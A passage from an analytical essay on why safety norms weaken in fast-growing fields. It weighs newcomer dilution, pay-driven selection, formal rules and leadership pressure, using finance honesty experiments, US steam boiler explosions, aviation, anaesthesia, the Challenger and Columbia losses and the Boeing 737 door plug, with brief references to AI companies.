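Shares also give her a reason to fear accidents, since an accident could ruin the company. But she can't lose more than her shares are worth. If the launch carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would make them worthless, her expected loss from going ahead is $40,000, while delaying would cost her $400,000 for certain. Shares therefore encourage caution about accidents that are likely and would mostly hurt the company, but much less about those that are unlikely or would mostly hurt outsiders.

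This incentive affects veterans as well as newcomers, and may affect veterans more, because people who joined before a company's value soared often hold the most valuable shares. If equity were the main reason for a decline in caution, veterans might be the most reluctant to speak up, which is the opposite of what selection would produce.

### Finance after the pay rise

US finance went through much the same change that critics of high pay fear. In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012), Philippon and Reshef traced the industry's wages and skills from 1909 to 2006. Finance paid about the same as the rest of the private sector between 1950 and 1980, but by 2006 its average worker earned 70% more. Finance workers earned the same as others with similar education until 1990, and 50% more by 2006. Chief executives in finance earned 250% more than those elsewhere.

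In finance, growth came well before unusually high pay. From 1945 to 1980 financial markets grew a great deal, and the industry hired more people of every kind. From 1980 to the mid-1990s it recruited highly skilled people at competitive wages. Growth, rising skill and unusually high pay coincided only after 1995. Philippon and Reshef link the influx of skill and the higher wages to deregulation, which made finance jobs more complex. An industry can evidently grow for decades without overpaying to attract people, so a fall in standards during that earlier growth would need another explanation.

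Pay in finance also became riskier, and more of it came later in a career. The extra risk may account for about half of the 50% premium. Deferred pay can discourage misconduct, because people who are dismissed risk losing a large later reward, but it can also discourage them from annoying their managers. Philippon and Reshef suggest that when investment banks changed from partnerships to publicly traded companies, managers may have had less reason to monitor their staff because less of their own money was at stake. However, their data cover pay and skills, and cannot show whether anyone became less careful.

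The best evidence of selection comes from a study of students. *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (Gill, Heinz and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trust game that 265 business and economics students played in Frankfurt in 2013. One player receives €8 and can send any part of it to another, and the experimenters triple whatever is sent. The second player then decides how much to return. More than six years later, the researchers reached 86% of the students. Those whose first permanent job was in finance had returned about 30% less in the game than those who started elsewhere. Even among the third who had been keenest on a finance career, those who got in had returned about half as much as those who ended up elsewhere.

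These students made their choices years before their first permanent job, and the link between untrustworthiness and wanting to work in finance held even among those with no experience of the industry. Banking culture is therefore unlikely to have produced the difference. It is unclear whether pay did, because nobody varied what the banks offered. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2015) examines the role of money more directly. It found that dishonest people in Denmark cared more about money and tended to choose better-paid private jobs over public service. By contrast, another study that Gill and colleagues review found that students in India who cheated in a laboratory task were keener on government work. A high salary is therefore only one of the things that can attract dishonest people to a job.

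### The bankers and the coin

The best-known experiment on bankers' honesty, reported in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), is some evidence against selection. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks. They asked half of the participants about their work and the other half about their leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin in private and reported the results, and could earn up to $200 by lying. The researchers could not tell whether any individual had lied, but they could tell when a group reported more winning tosses than chance would explain.

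Bankers who had just answered questions about leisure were honest on average, while those who had been thinking about work cheated significantly more. A similar test on 133 people from other industries found no such effect. Maréchal told Scientific American, in *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, that the key question was whether banking makes people dishonest or dishonest people choose banking. The honesty of the leisure group suggests that the banks had not simply hired cheats. Thinking about work may have reminded people of their colleagues' norms, or equally of how the public sees bankers.

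Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019) and did not find the effect. According to Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019), they tested 620 commercial bankers at a large institution in the Asia Pacific region and 148 at a medium-sized one in the Middle East. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that the bankers were equally honest whether the winnings went to them or to charity.

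Rahwan's team had approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Banks with something to hide had good reason to refuse after the publicity in 2014. Cohn and colleagues also pointed out that the bank in their original study did trading and investment banking and was involved in several legal disputes over its conduct. The later experiment is good evidence against a dishonest culture common to all banks, but we can infer little from it about the banks that worried people most. Neither experiment compared well-paid bankers with poorly paid ones, so they don't show what effect pay has.

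The bankers' honesty is compatible with the students' lack of generosity because Cohn and colleagues measured lying, while Gill and colleagues measured how much people gave back when they were free to keep everything. Someone can refuse to lie and still keep the €24. That combination would be worrying in a hazardous field, where people can follow every rule and still impose risks on others.

### Commitment, skill and the power to refuse

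The main objection to this view is that concern for public service is not the same as concern for safety. The water utility's crews handed back jobs largely because that was how competent people worked. An engineer who took a job for the salary may test more meticulously than a colleague who resents delays because they believe the technology will save lives. The Mexican finding on conscientiousness, which favours higher pay, may matter more for safety than the finding on compassion.

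High pay also attracts skilled people, and their skill directly prevents some accidents. Chernobyl's operators, for example, needed to understand their reactor at least as much as they needed good intentions. But companies that outbid everyone else for skilled people can leave too few for their regulators. Philippon and Reshef found that in 1980, top finance executives earned 10 times as much as the highest-paid regulators who were not political appointees. By 2005 the ratio was more than 60, which they suggest as one explanation for lax supervision.

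High pay can also make it easier to refuse unsafe work, because someone with savings and other job offers risks less by objecting than someone who needs next month's wages. Some of AI's highly paid researchers do press for caution. In Mexico, applicants from the high-wage sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, which suggests that they had better alternatives. But this argument works best for money that people have already received, since an employee with $3 million in unvested shares could lose them by leaving.

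### What boom-time recruits should do differently

If high pay selects less careful people, those who joined at boom-time pay will stop work less often, report fewer of their own errors and raise fewer concerns about a launch than earlier recruits in the same jobs. The gap should remain when researchers compare the two groups after equal time in the field. If dilution is the cause instead, boom-time recruits should catch up after enough time with experienced colleagues. A fair comparison would also have to account for earlier recruits who have already left and for company shares, since the two groups may have very different amounts to lose.

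The closest existing test again comes from finance. In *How Does the Economy Shape the Financial Advisory Profession?*, Law and Zuo (2021) found that US financial advisers who started their careers in recessions were less likely to commit misconduct, even compared with colleagues in the same firm and place at the same time. The difference lasted throughout their careers, as the selection view would predict. But Law notes in a summary, *Forged by hard times*, that differences in personal characteristics do not fully explain the gap. Starting out in hard times may itself have made people more careful. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure recruits' caution before they start work, as Gill and colleagues did with trustworthiness, and then follow them into the job.

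## The view that growth replaces informal norms with better formal ones

Dilution and selection both concern the people who enter a field. A more hopeful view is that a growing field depends less on how careful those people are, because growth brings formalisation, in which written rules, training requirements, licences and inspection replace informal norms. People who hold this view can accept that newcomers weaken the old habits and still expect the rules that follow to protect people better.

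Informal norms suit small groups, where people can watch one another. A workshop of 20 people has 190 pairs of colleagues, so everyone can know who cuts corners. A field of 2,000 has almost two million pairs, so most members will never meet, and someone with a bad reputation at one company can find work at another where nobody has heard about it.

Growth also makes better protection affordable. Blowing up test boilers costs the same whether ten firms or a thousand use the results, and a large field can employ people who do nothing but inspect equipment or investigate accidents. Growth gives these specialists more accidents to study. Suppose a hidden fault causes one crash in every 100,000 flights. If airlines make 10,000 flights a year, they will see such a crash about once a decade and may blame bad luck. If they make a million, they will see about ten a year, and investigators can find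 what the crashes have in common. Ten crashes a year also frighten the public, which makes it easier to pass safety laws.

### How an occupation becomes a profession

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), the sociologist Harold Wilensky compared the histories of American occupations and found a typical order of events by which they acquired formal standards. People start doing the work full time, set up training schools and form a professional association. They then campaign for a law that reserves the work for licensed members, and finally adopt a formal code of ethics.

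Most of these steps are easier for a large field. A school needs enough students to pay its teachers, and an association needs enough members to fund committees that write standards. Licensing matters most to the argument about growth because it restores some of the power that reputation has in a small group. A person who loses a licence cannot simply move to another employer.

Other sociologists are more sceptical, because licences also keep out competitors and raise members' incomes. A profession can therefore become well organised without making anyone safer, and the only way to tell whether safety has improved is to look at accidents.

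### Steam boilers in the United States

James Watt, whose engines used low-pressure steam, opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and boilers did explode. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells the story as a lesson for software engineers in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She cites an official estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Reformers' calls for standard training for steam engineers, including a proposal for a federal academy, came to nothing.

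The steamboat trade had the staffing problem that the dilution argument describes. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, studied boats on the Mississippi and other western rivers, where crews travelled ten times as many miles in 1837 as in 1825, an increase of about 21% a year. Engineers were always scarce. Some served apprenticeships of only three months, and critics accused them of negligence and drunkenness. Pilots had a much better reputation. Owners could recruit them from the keelboats and barges that already worked the rivers, but no older trade could supply steam engineers.

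Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati, and a stronger one in 1852. The second law created a federal inspection service. Its inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure, and they could license engineers and pilots. Owners had pushed for licensing, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that it may have kept those who paid for qualified engineers from being undercut by competitors who hired cheaper men.

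The table adds up their yearly estimates for boiler explosions on the western rivers.

| Years | Person-miles travelled | Deaths (rounded) | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1829–36 | 2.1 billion | 450 | 0.22 |
| 1837–44 | 6.0 billion | 780 | 0.13 |
| 1845–52 | 12.0 billion | 1,190 | 0.10 |
| 1853–60 | 20.8 billion | 580 | 0.03 |

Travel was becoming safer per mile well before Congress did anything effective, but it grew so fast that more people died. After 1852 deaths halved even though travel kept growing. Langlois and colleagues tested both laws statistically and found no effect from the first and a large one from the second. They also projected the earlier trend forward. Explosions per mile were less than a quarter of the projected rate in 1853 but 58% of it by 1860, so the second law may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

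Some of those improvements were technical. Boilers usually exploded at or near a dock, because the engine's main shaft drove the water pump, so the pump stopped when the boat did while the fire kept burning. Shortly before 1852, owners widely adopted a separate pump that worked while the boat was docked. Knowledge about explosions had also spread. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had used federal money to disprove several popular theories of why boilers exploded, but it printed only 500 copies of its report. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one. Langlois and colleagues think this research may have saved more lives than the regulations did.

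The average risk had fallen a long way, but the law did not prevent the worst explosion of all. In April 1865, three boilers blew up on the overcrowded *Sultana* near Memphis, and more than 1,500 people died, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. That is more than explosions had killed on the western rivers in the eight years up to 1852.

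Formal rules took much longer to arrive on land, because the 1852 law covered only steamboats. In 1866 a group in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the insurer now called HSB, which sold inspections and insurance together to give owners a reason to let inspectors in. Explosions continued, and the United States had 170 in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881). In 1905 a boiler explosion in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58. ASME then drafted rules for Massachusetts and in 1914 produced a national boiler code, over the objections of manufacturers who disliked limits on pressure and railway managers who wanted separate rules.

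The code had no force until states adopted it, and they did so unevenly. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 different stamps of approval. State inspectors formed a national board in 1919 to agree on a single stamp. South Carolina's boiler law was still new in 2005, when the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors published an article on why the law had taken so long.

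Boilers eventually became much safer. In 1905, they killed 383 people in the United States. In the ten years to about 2001, boilers and other pressure vessels killed just under 13 people a year in North America, ACHR News reports. Better rules were only one of the causes. Manufacturers also replaced wrought iron with steel, began to X-ray their welds and added reliable flame controls. Electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, so fewer people worked beside a boiler.

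The difference between the United States and Britain is harder to explain by technology. Only 14 people died in Britain in 1905, though its population was about half that of the United States. Leveson, in a history for IEEE PSES, credits the high standards that Britain had begun to enforce in the late nineteenth century. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916), blamed America's higher casualties partly on a national spirit of "hustle" and partly on decades of unparalleled industrial growth. He predicted that casualties would fall as compensation laws and safety work spread. Fitch thus applied the dilution view to the past and the formalisation view to the future, and the two are compatible if formal rules are introduced late.

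### Commercial aviation

The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, twelve years after the first scheduled airline flights. Because airlines carried only a few thousand passengers that year, few had died before the first rules existed. Later rules often followed disasters. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a single federal aviation agency.

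Arnold Barnett of MIT measures airline safety as the chance of being killed per boarding. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (MIT News) reports that this risk fell worldwide from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. That is a 39-fold drop, or a halving about every ten years. Over roughly the same period, air travel grew from about 300 million passengers in 1970 to four billion in 2017. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, counts seven passengers killed in accidents in 2017. About 11,400 would have died that year at the 1968–77 risk.

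Barnett suggests that technology, extensive training and the work of US safety agencies all contributed, but his figures do not separate their effects. Comparing countries helps a little. In the two safest groups of countries, about one passenger in 80 million died in 2018–22. In all other countries the risk was 36.5 times as high, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Airlines everywhere buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so aircraft design cannot explain a gap that large. Strict oversight might explain it, but so might the newer aircraft and better-equipped airports in richer countries.

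Aviation is the most impressive example of formal safety, but it is a weak test of what happens in a boom, because passenger numbers grew only 5% to 6% a year over those decades. If the workforce grew at a similar pace, experienced people still greatly outnumbered newcomers and airlines had time to write and teach rules, neither of which is true of a field that doubles every year.

### Anaesthesia

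Surgeons in Boston first demonstrated ether in public in 1846, but American anaesthetists did not adopt national standards for monitoring patients until 1986. Nobody knows how many patients died from anaesthesia in those 140 years. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* puts the death rate in 1940 at one in 1,000 anaesthetics. Recent estimates put it at about one in 15,000, even though patients are now older and sicker.

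The standards came after decades of research on what went wrong. According to *Litigation in Anesthesia and Intensive Care Units*, Beecher and Todd's 1954 report on anaesthetic deaths helped to identify anaesthesia as a public health problem. In 1978 the engineer Jeffrey Cooper and his colleagues published a study of "critical incidents", mistakes and equipment failures that harmed a patient or could have done. Studying incidents is useful because deaths are too rare for a hospital to learn much from them. For *Critical Incident Reporting in Anaesthesia* (2009), Gupta, Naithani and colleagues collected voluntary reports at a hospital in India that gave 14,134 anaesthetics in a year. At a rate of one death per 15,000 anaesthetics, a hospital of that size would see about one death a year, while near misses can reveal the same hazards sooner.

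The 1986 standards required a qualified person to stay with the patient throughout and to keep checking breathing, circulation and oxygen. Some anaesthetists had always done this as a matter of good practice. New monitors made the checks easier, and expensive malpractice claims gave hospitals another reason to insist on them.

Deaths fell afterwards, but most of the improvement since 1940 seems to have come earlier. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* finds that death rates in studies from recent decades are two to three times lower than in those from the 1980s. If the total improvement was 15-fold, anaesthesia must have become at least five times safer before the standards could have had much effect. Better drugs, equipment and specialist training probably explain this. The estimate is rough because researchers in different periods disagreed about which deaths to blame on the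 anaesthetic.

The size of the improvement also depends on which deaths researchers count. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery*, which combines 35 studies, found that deaths during or soon after emergency operations fell from 227 per 10,000 before 2000 to 46 afterwards. Deaths within 30 days fell only from 346 to 292, a difference that chance could explain. Many of those patients were dying of the illness that had brought them to surgery, which no monitoring standard could cure. But a hospital that counted only deaths in the operating theatre would overestimate how many lives it had saved.

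### Rules on paper

The most serious objection to the formalisation view is that organisations can adopt rules without changing what they do. John Meyer and Brian Rowan made the classic argument in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations need outsiders to regard them as responsible, so they set up the departments and procedures that responsible organisations are supposed to have. Some of these get in the way of the work, so managers keep them separate from it and avoid inspecting the work too closely, which would expose the difference between the procedures and the practice. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. The water utility's crews decoupled on a small scale when they ticked off hazard controls that were impossible to carry out.

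America's first steamboat law, passed in 1838, led to decoupling on a large scale. To keep inspectors independent, Congress excluded anyone with an interest in making steam engines or boilers. But inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 that the boat's owner paid them for each inspection, and the law did not specify what they should look for. Langlois and colleagues report that inspections were often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could do little good, because looking at a boiler does not reveal whether it will hold.

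Defenders of formal rules can reply that Congress fixed both faults in 1852. The government paid the new inspectors, and the pressure test gave a result that owners could not dispute. Insurance can have a similar effect, since an insurer that passes bad boilers has to pay for the explosions. Fitch reports that inspection took about half of boiler insurers' premiums, and that spending less on it risked much larger losses. The US nuclear industry later tried having companies inspect one another through a shared body. So the danger of decoupling depends on who pays the inspectors and whether they test the equipment or the paperwork. The same questions apply to new AI laws and audits.

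This reply is only partly reassuring. Congress took 14 years to replace a law that plainly did not work, and by Langlois and colleagues' estimates, explosions on the western rivers killed about 1,560 people from 1839 to 1852. A useless rule can also be worse than none if it leads the public to think the problem has been dealt with.

### When rules replace judgement

Rules can also make people worse at noticing what the rules leave out. The ethics board's engineers at Company B could have followed every rule in their code and still built something dangerous. People who spend their time proving that they complied have less time to think about the hazard. Newcomers who learn only the rules may never learn the reasons for them.

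Rule-makers can also be wrong about the technology. Under the 1852 law, the Treasury Department introduced a patented safety device, Evans's safety guard, to western steamboats, and working engineers resisted it. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats the episode as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service. An informal norm would have been easier to drop, since engineers could have stopped using the device.

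But the engineers' own judgement had a poor record. Before the Franklin Institute's experiments, many people believed that boilers exploded because the water inside turned into hydrogen and oxygen. Rules also do not have to replace judgement. A rule that requires an anaesthetist to be present and to use a monitor ensures that a skilled person has the facts. The monitor shows that a patient's oxygen is falling, sometimes before anyone could see it, and the anaesthetist still has to work out why.

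Even so, formal standards seem to work better on equipment than on people. ACHR News reports that after almost a century of boiler codes, human error was the leading cause of accidents with boilers and pressure vessels in North America. This partly reflects the codes' success, because fewer boilers now fail on their own. It also means that preventing the remaining accidents depends on the everyday care that informal norms are meant to encourage.

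### The fields we remember

Boilers, aviation and anaesthesia are famous examples because people made them safer, so they are weak evidence of how often growth leads to better protection. In American bituminous coal mines, the yearly death rate rose from about 2.5 per thousand workers in the early 1890s to 3.5 in the early 1900s, while the rate in British mines fell. Other industries, such as asbestos, grew for decades while their workers died of diseases that took years to appear.

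Comparisons within a field partly answer this objection, because they include the places where protection came late. American factories had far more fatal boiler explosions than British ones, and the risk of flying still differs greatly between countries. These comparisons suggest that formal protection works once a field has it, but they don't show that growth reliably produces it. British industry had the safer boilers even though it was growing more slowly than American industry.

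The famous cases also involved hazards that were easy to learn from. A boiler explosion killed dozens of people at most, with rare exceptions, and left wreckage that engineers could examine. Hundreds of boilers exploded before Congress passed an effective law. Leveson warned in her article for IEEE PSES that computers could come to control systems in which even a few accidents would be disastrous. Engineers in such a field cannot wait for accidents to show which rules they need. They would have to learn from near misses, as anaesthetists did, or from tests like the Franklin Institute's.

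### Safer per flight, after a lag

The formalisation view predicts that harm per unit of activity, such as deaths per flight, will fall after a lag as a field grows, even if informal norms weaken. The dilution view predicts that it will rise while the share of newcomers is high. Researchers need to measure norms and accidents separately to distinguish between these views. If veterans are right that standards of conduct have slipped, but each flight or operation is still becoming safer, formal protection or better technology must be compensating. Comparing places that use the same technology under different rules would help show which is responsible.

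A lower risk per flight does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If activity grows at a continuous rate g and the risk per unit of activity falls at a rate r, total harm grows at g − r. On the western rivers before 1852, g was much larger than r, so the public saw more and more disasters even though boats were becoming safer. In aviation, r has been slightly larger than g. A field that doubles every year would have to halve its risk every year to keep the number of deaths constant, whereas commercial aviation took about a decade for each halving.

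The length of the lag before formal rules arrive matters as much as the direction of the trend. For steamboats, 36 years passed between 1816, the first year in the official count of explosions, and an effective law. For American factories, almost half a century passed between the first boiler insurer and a national code. Anyone who expects formal rules to make a fast-growing field safer should say in advance how long that will take, because otherwise any bad accident record can be explained as part of the lag.

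## The view that competition and leadership erode norms, not newcomers

People who blame competition and leadership for declining caution point out that formal rules protect people only while those in charge are willing to lose time and money by following them. In their account, a race for money or prestige makes leaders hire quickly and also changes what they reward, so managers win promotion for launching on time and have to explain any delay. Competition therefore produces both growth and weak norms, even though neither causes the other.

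Suppose a company doubles its staff in the same year that it starts paying bonuses for meeting launch dates, and the share of safety checks that people skip rises from 5% to 15%. If veterans now skip 15% of their checks too, the bonuses are the more likely cause, although an observer would probably blame the newcomers. The best evidence for this view therefore comes from places where experienced people became less cautious without rapid hiring.

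### How NASA came to accept a damaged joint

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never reach either.

Gas first burned an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), a sociologist's study first published in 1996, traces how NASA and its contractor handled such damage from then on. Each time, engineers reported a sign of danger, NASA formally acknowledged it, the engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At the next review, they compared any new damage with what they had last accepted instead of the original design. Vaughan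 called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm.

Most of the individual judgements look reasonable. After the first damage, engineers adjusted the heat-resistant putty that shielded the rings, and the next flight showed no damage. When damage returned in 1984, they calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. They now accepted, up to a limit, damage that the design had ruled out. In 1985 gas burned through a primary ring and reached the backup, which held. NASA formally constrained further launches, then waived the constraint for one flight after another. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

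On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, tried to stop it. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. In a conference call with NASA, they recommended waiting until the joints were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature on the coldest flight so far, when a lot of gas had leaked past a primary ring. NASA managers objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The engineers did not have enough data to persuade them, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for about half an hour. One executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to launch, without giving the engineers who had objected a vote.

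Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes managers and engineers who were convinced that, having followed all the rules, they had done everything possible to keep the crew safe. She rejects the explanation that reckless managers broke the rules. The people involved were experienced, and NASA employed far fewer staff than at the height of the Apollo programme, so newcomers had not swamped it. They had also stopped flights for faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the joint seemed less urgent because the evidence was ambiguous. Flights without damage followed flights with it, the worst results seemed to come from freak conditions, and after a while damage was so common that it looked like normal operation.

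NASA's leaders had made it hard to pause over an ambiguous problem. They needed to keep to a schedule to get money from Congress each year. They declared the shuttle operational after four test flights, and they cut the safety workforce as the number of flights rose. Senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for information, so at each review they passed the earlier judgement upwards.

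*Challenger* shows that experience does not protect a safety norm. It is weaker evidence that competition erodes one, because people can get used to a warning that has done no harm even when nobody is hurrying them. The loss of *Columbia* seventeen years later strengthens the case for pressure, because it happened despite reforms. After *Challenger*, NASA transferred or retired the managers it held responsible, opened its reviews to more engineers and promised to put safety before the schedule. *Columbia* was lost after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing during launch. Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10% of the flights for which there is visual evidence, and engineers had come to treat it as they had treated the burned rings.

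Vaughan, who worked for the board that investigated *Columbia*, argues that NASA had replaced people and procedures but the pressures on it remained. The White House and Congress still made the budget decisions that had forced it to economize, and its safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. This is close to an experiment in changing the staff without changing the incentives, although forgetting over the 17 years may also have contributed, and Vaughan accepts that nobody can tell how much.

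### How ordinary work drifts towards danger

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers a general explanation for this kind of decline. Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø laboratory, pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes bankrupt, beyond the second, the work is more than people will put up with, and beyond the third, the work becomes unsafe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

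Work can become unsafe without anyone deciding to make it so. People vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and they keep the variations that save time or money. The drift is hard to notice where several safeguards protect against the same error. Suppose a factory makes ten dangerous errors a year and has three independent checks that each catch nine errors in ten. An error will get past all three about once a century. If staff stop doing one of the checks, an error will get through about once a decade. They save time every day and have about a 60% chance of seeing no accident in the next five years.

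Different people may drop different safeguards without knowing what the others have dropped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made decisions that saved money or time, and none could see how those decisions would combine.

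Rasmussen's account of shipping also suggests that competition can weaken caution without growth or the newcomers it brings. In the depressed market of the 1980s, he writes, competition neutralised the insurers and national authorities that should have restrained shipowners.

But the model supports only part of the case against leaders. The push towards less effort comes from workers themselves and would exist even under the most careful management. The water utility's crews skimped on the slow parts of their vehicle inspections although the company required them. Leaders can counter this with safety campaigns, but Rasmussen warns that these work only as long as they continue. He prefers to make the safety boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He also points out that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, so investigators can always find a violation after an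 accident. His own model is hard to refute for a similar reason, because investigators can just as easily find somebody who was saving money.

### Boeing

Boeing is a harder case, because it had both management failures and inexperienced staff. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed the aircraft while competing with a new Airbus model, and its managers wanted airlines to be able to switch to it without training pilots in a simulator. A US House committee later blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, management's lack of openness and weak federal oversight. An influx of new factory workers cannot explain these decisions about design and disclosure, which an established company made.

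The crashes did, however, help create a shortage of experience. Boeing cut production and stopped replacing people who left, and many older employees retired during the pandemic. In 2022 it began hiring to raise production again, and many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. A Boeing executive estimated that the share of 737 staff with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% to between 25% and 30% in a decade. The share of newcomers rose because veterans had left, since the factory was still making fewer aircraft than before the crashes.

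On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 at about 14,800 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The federal accident investigators' report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (NTSB, 2025), traces the failure to two days in September 2023 at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington.

Workers had found five faulty rivets beside the plug. To reach them, somebody had to remove the four bolts holding the plug in place and open it. Boeing's procedure required a written removal record, which would have triggered a later inspection. Somebody had noted in the work log the evening before that this record had to come first, but nobody wrote it. The door team's expert on plugs, who had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years, was on leave. The four other team members investigators interviewed had less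 than two years' experience with those doors and had never opened a plug. The next evening, when no door staff were on duty, somebody closed the plug without the bolts. An inspector then approved the rivet work after checking only the paperwork, not the aircraft.

The investigators reached a conclusion about each factor.

| Factor | The investigators' conclusion |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced workers | One of several barriers that failed, but such a workforce can still meet safety standards with good training, guidance and oversight |
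| Training | Unstructured, undocumented and mostly about routine tasks |
| Written procedure | Too long and unclear, with compliance problems for at least ten years |
| Management of the hiring | Boeing never assessed the risks of relying on less experienced staff |
| Federal oversight | Inspectors' systems could not identify repeated failures to follow the procedure |

The NTSB named Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, which fits the view that leaders are responsible. The procedure's history also fits this view, because Boeing had revised the instructions 11 times since 2013, well before the wave of inexperienced recruits, and workers had repeatedly removed parts without the required records.

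But nobody admitted to opening the plug, so the investigators could not tell whether that person lacked the training to understand why the record mattered. It may have been a newcomer who did not know the rule or a veteran who took a familiar shortcut. Length of service is also an unreliable guide, because one of the four people who were new to the doors had been at Boeing for 15 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reports that workers told investigators both that they felt pressed to work too fast and that they had to do jobs they were not qualified for.

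### How leaders lose their veterans

Leaders can drive experienced people out even without a crash or a pandemic. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, studied staff turnover at 101 young technology firms in Silicon Valley between 1991 and 1995. They asked each firm's founder and its chief executive at the time what kind of organisation they had in mind. They coded three elements of the answers: what was meant to tie employees to the firm (affection for it, interesting work or money), how the firm would control their work, and what it looked for in recruits. They counted how many of these elements differed between the founder's model and the chief executive's.

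Firms that had changed more elements of their model lost more people. In the simplest version of the analysis, estimated yearly turnover was about 7% where no element had changed and 21% where all three had. Those who left seem to have been mainly long-serving staff. The share of employees with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower for each element that changed, even after allowing for recent turnover. Appointing a new chief executive made no clear difference once the researchers took account of changes to the model.

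Baron and colleagues also found that turnover was higher at firms that moved to a bureaucratic model, from either the usual engineering culture or no coherent model, than at similar firms that did not change. This weakens the case for using formal rules to make up for weaker informal norms, because introducing the rules may drive out the people who know those norms.

The study did not measure safety, and the researchers could not date the changes precisely. Some firms may have changed their model because people were already leaving. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because several of the changes associated with the highest turnover would have been strange ways to keep staff.

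Turnover of this size would not do much damage by itself. In the small model of commitment, with a growth rate of 0.2, raising yearly departures from 7% to 21% lowers the share of members who keep the norm by only five percentage points, from 79% to 74%. The damage would be greater if the most careful veterans left first. That could happen if they had joined because the founders were cautious, and felt that new leaders had broken a promise.

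### Whether newcomers notice what veterans accept

If veterans can come to see a burned O-ring as normal, newcomers might protect a norm because they are not yet used to seeing it violated. In July 1985 Richard Cook, a budget analyst who had joined NASA only weeks earlier, warned in a memo that failure of the booster seals would be catastrophic. He had learned of the danger by asking NASA's own engineers, but he was still alarmed by it. As a new budget analyst, he had little power to stop a launch.

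A newcomer needs a standard of comparison to notice a lapse. Boeing had traditionally recruited from suppliers, airlines, repair shops and military bases, where workers could have learned how others handled a removed part. Many of those hired after the pandemic had no such background. By early 2023, more experienced workers at Renton were reporting that the newer ones needed more training. The investigators also warned that people who train colleagues on the job can pass on bad norms along with good ones.

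Newcomers may not stay alert to danger for long. In Srivastava and colleagues' email study, new employees wrote like their coworkers by the end of their first year. If people get used to risky shortcuts as quickly, a company has about a year to ask its recruits what strikes them as dangerous. The most useful critics are probably experienced recruits from a stricter field, and a company has to give them enough authority to delay the work.

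### When pressure meets inexperience

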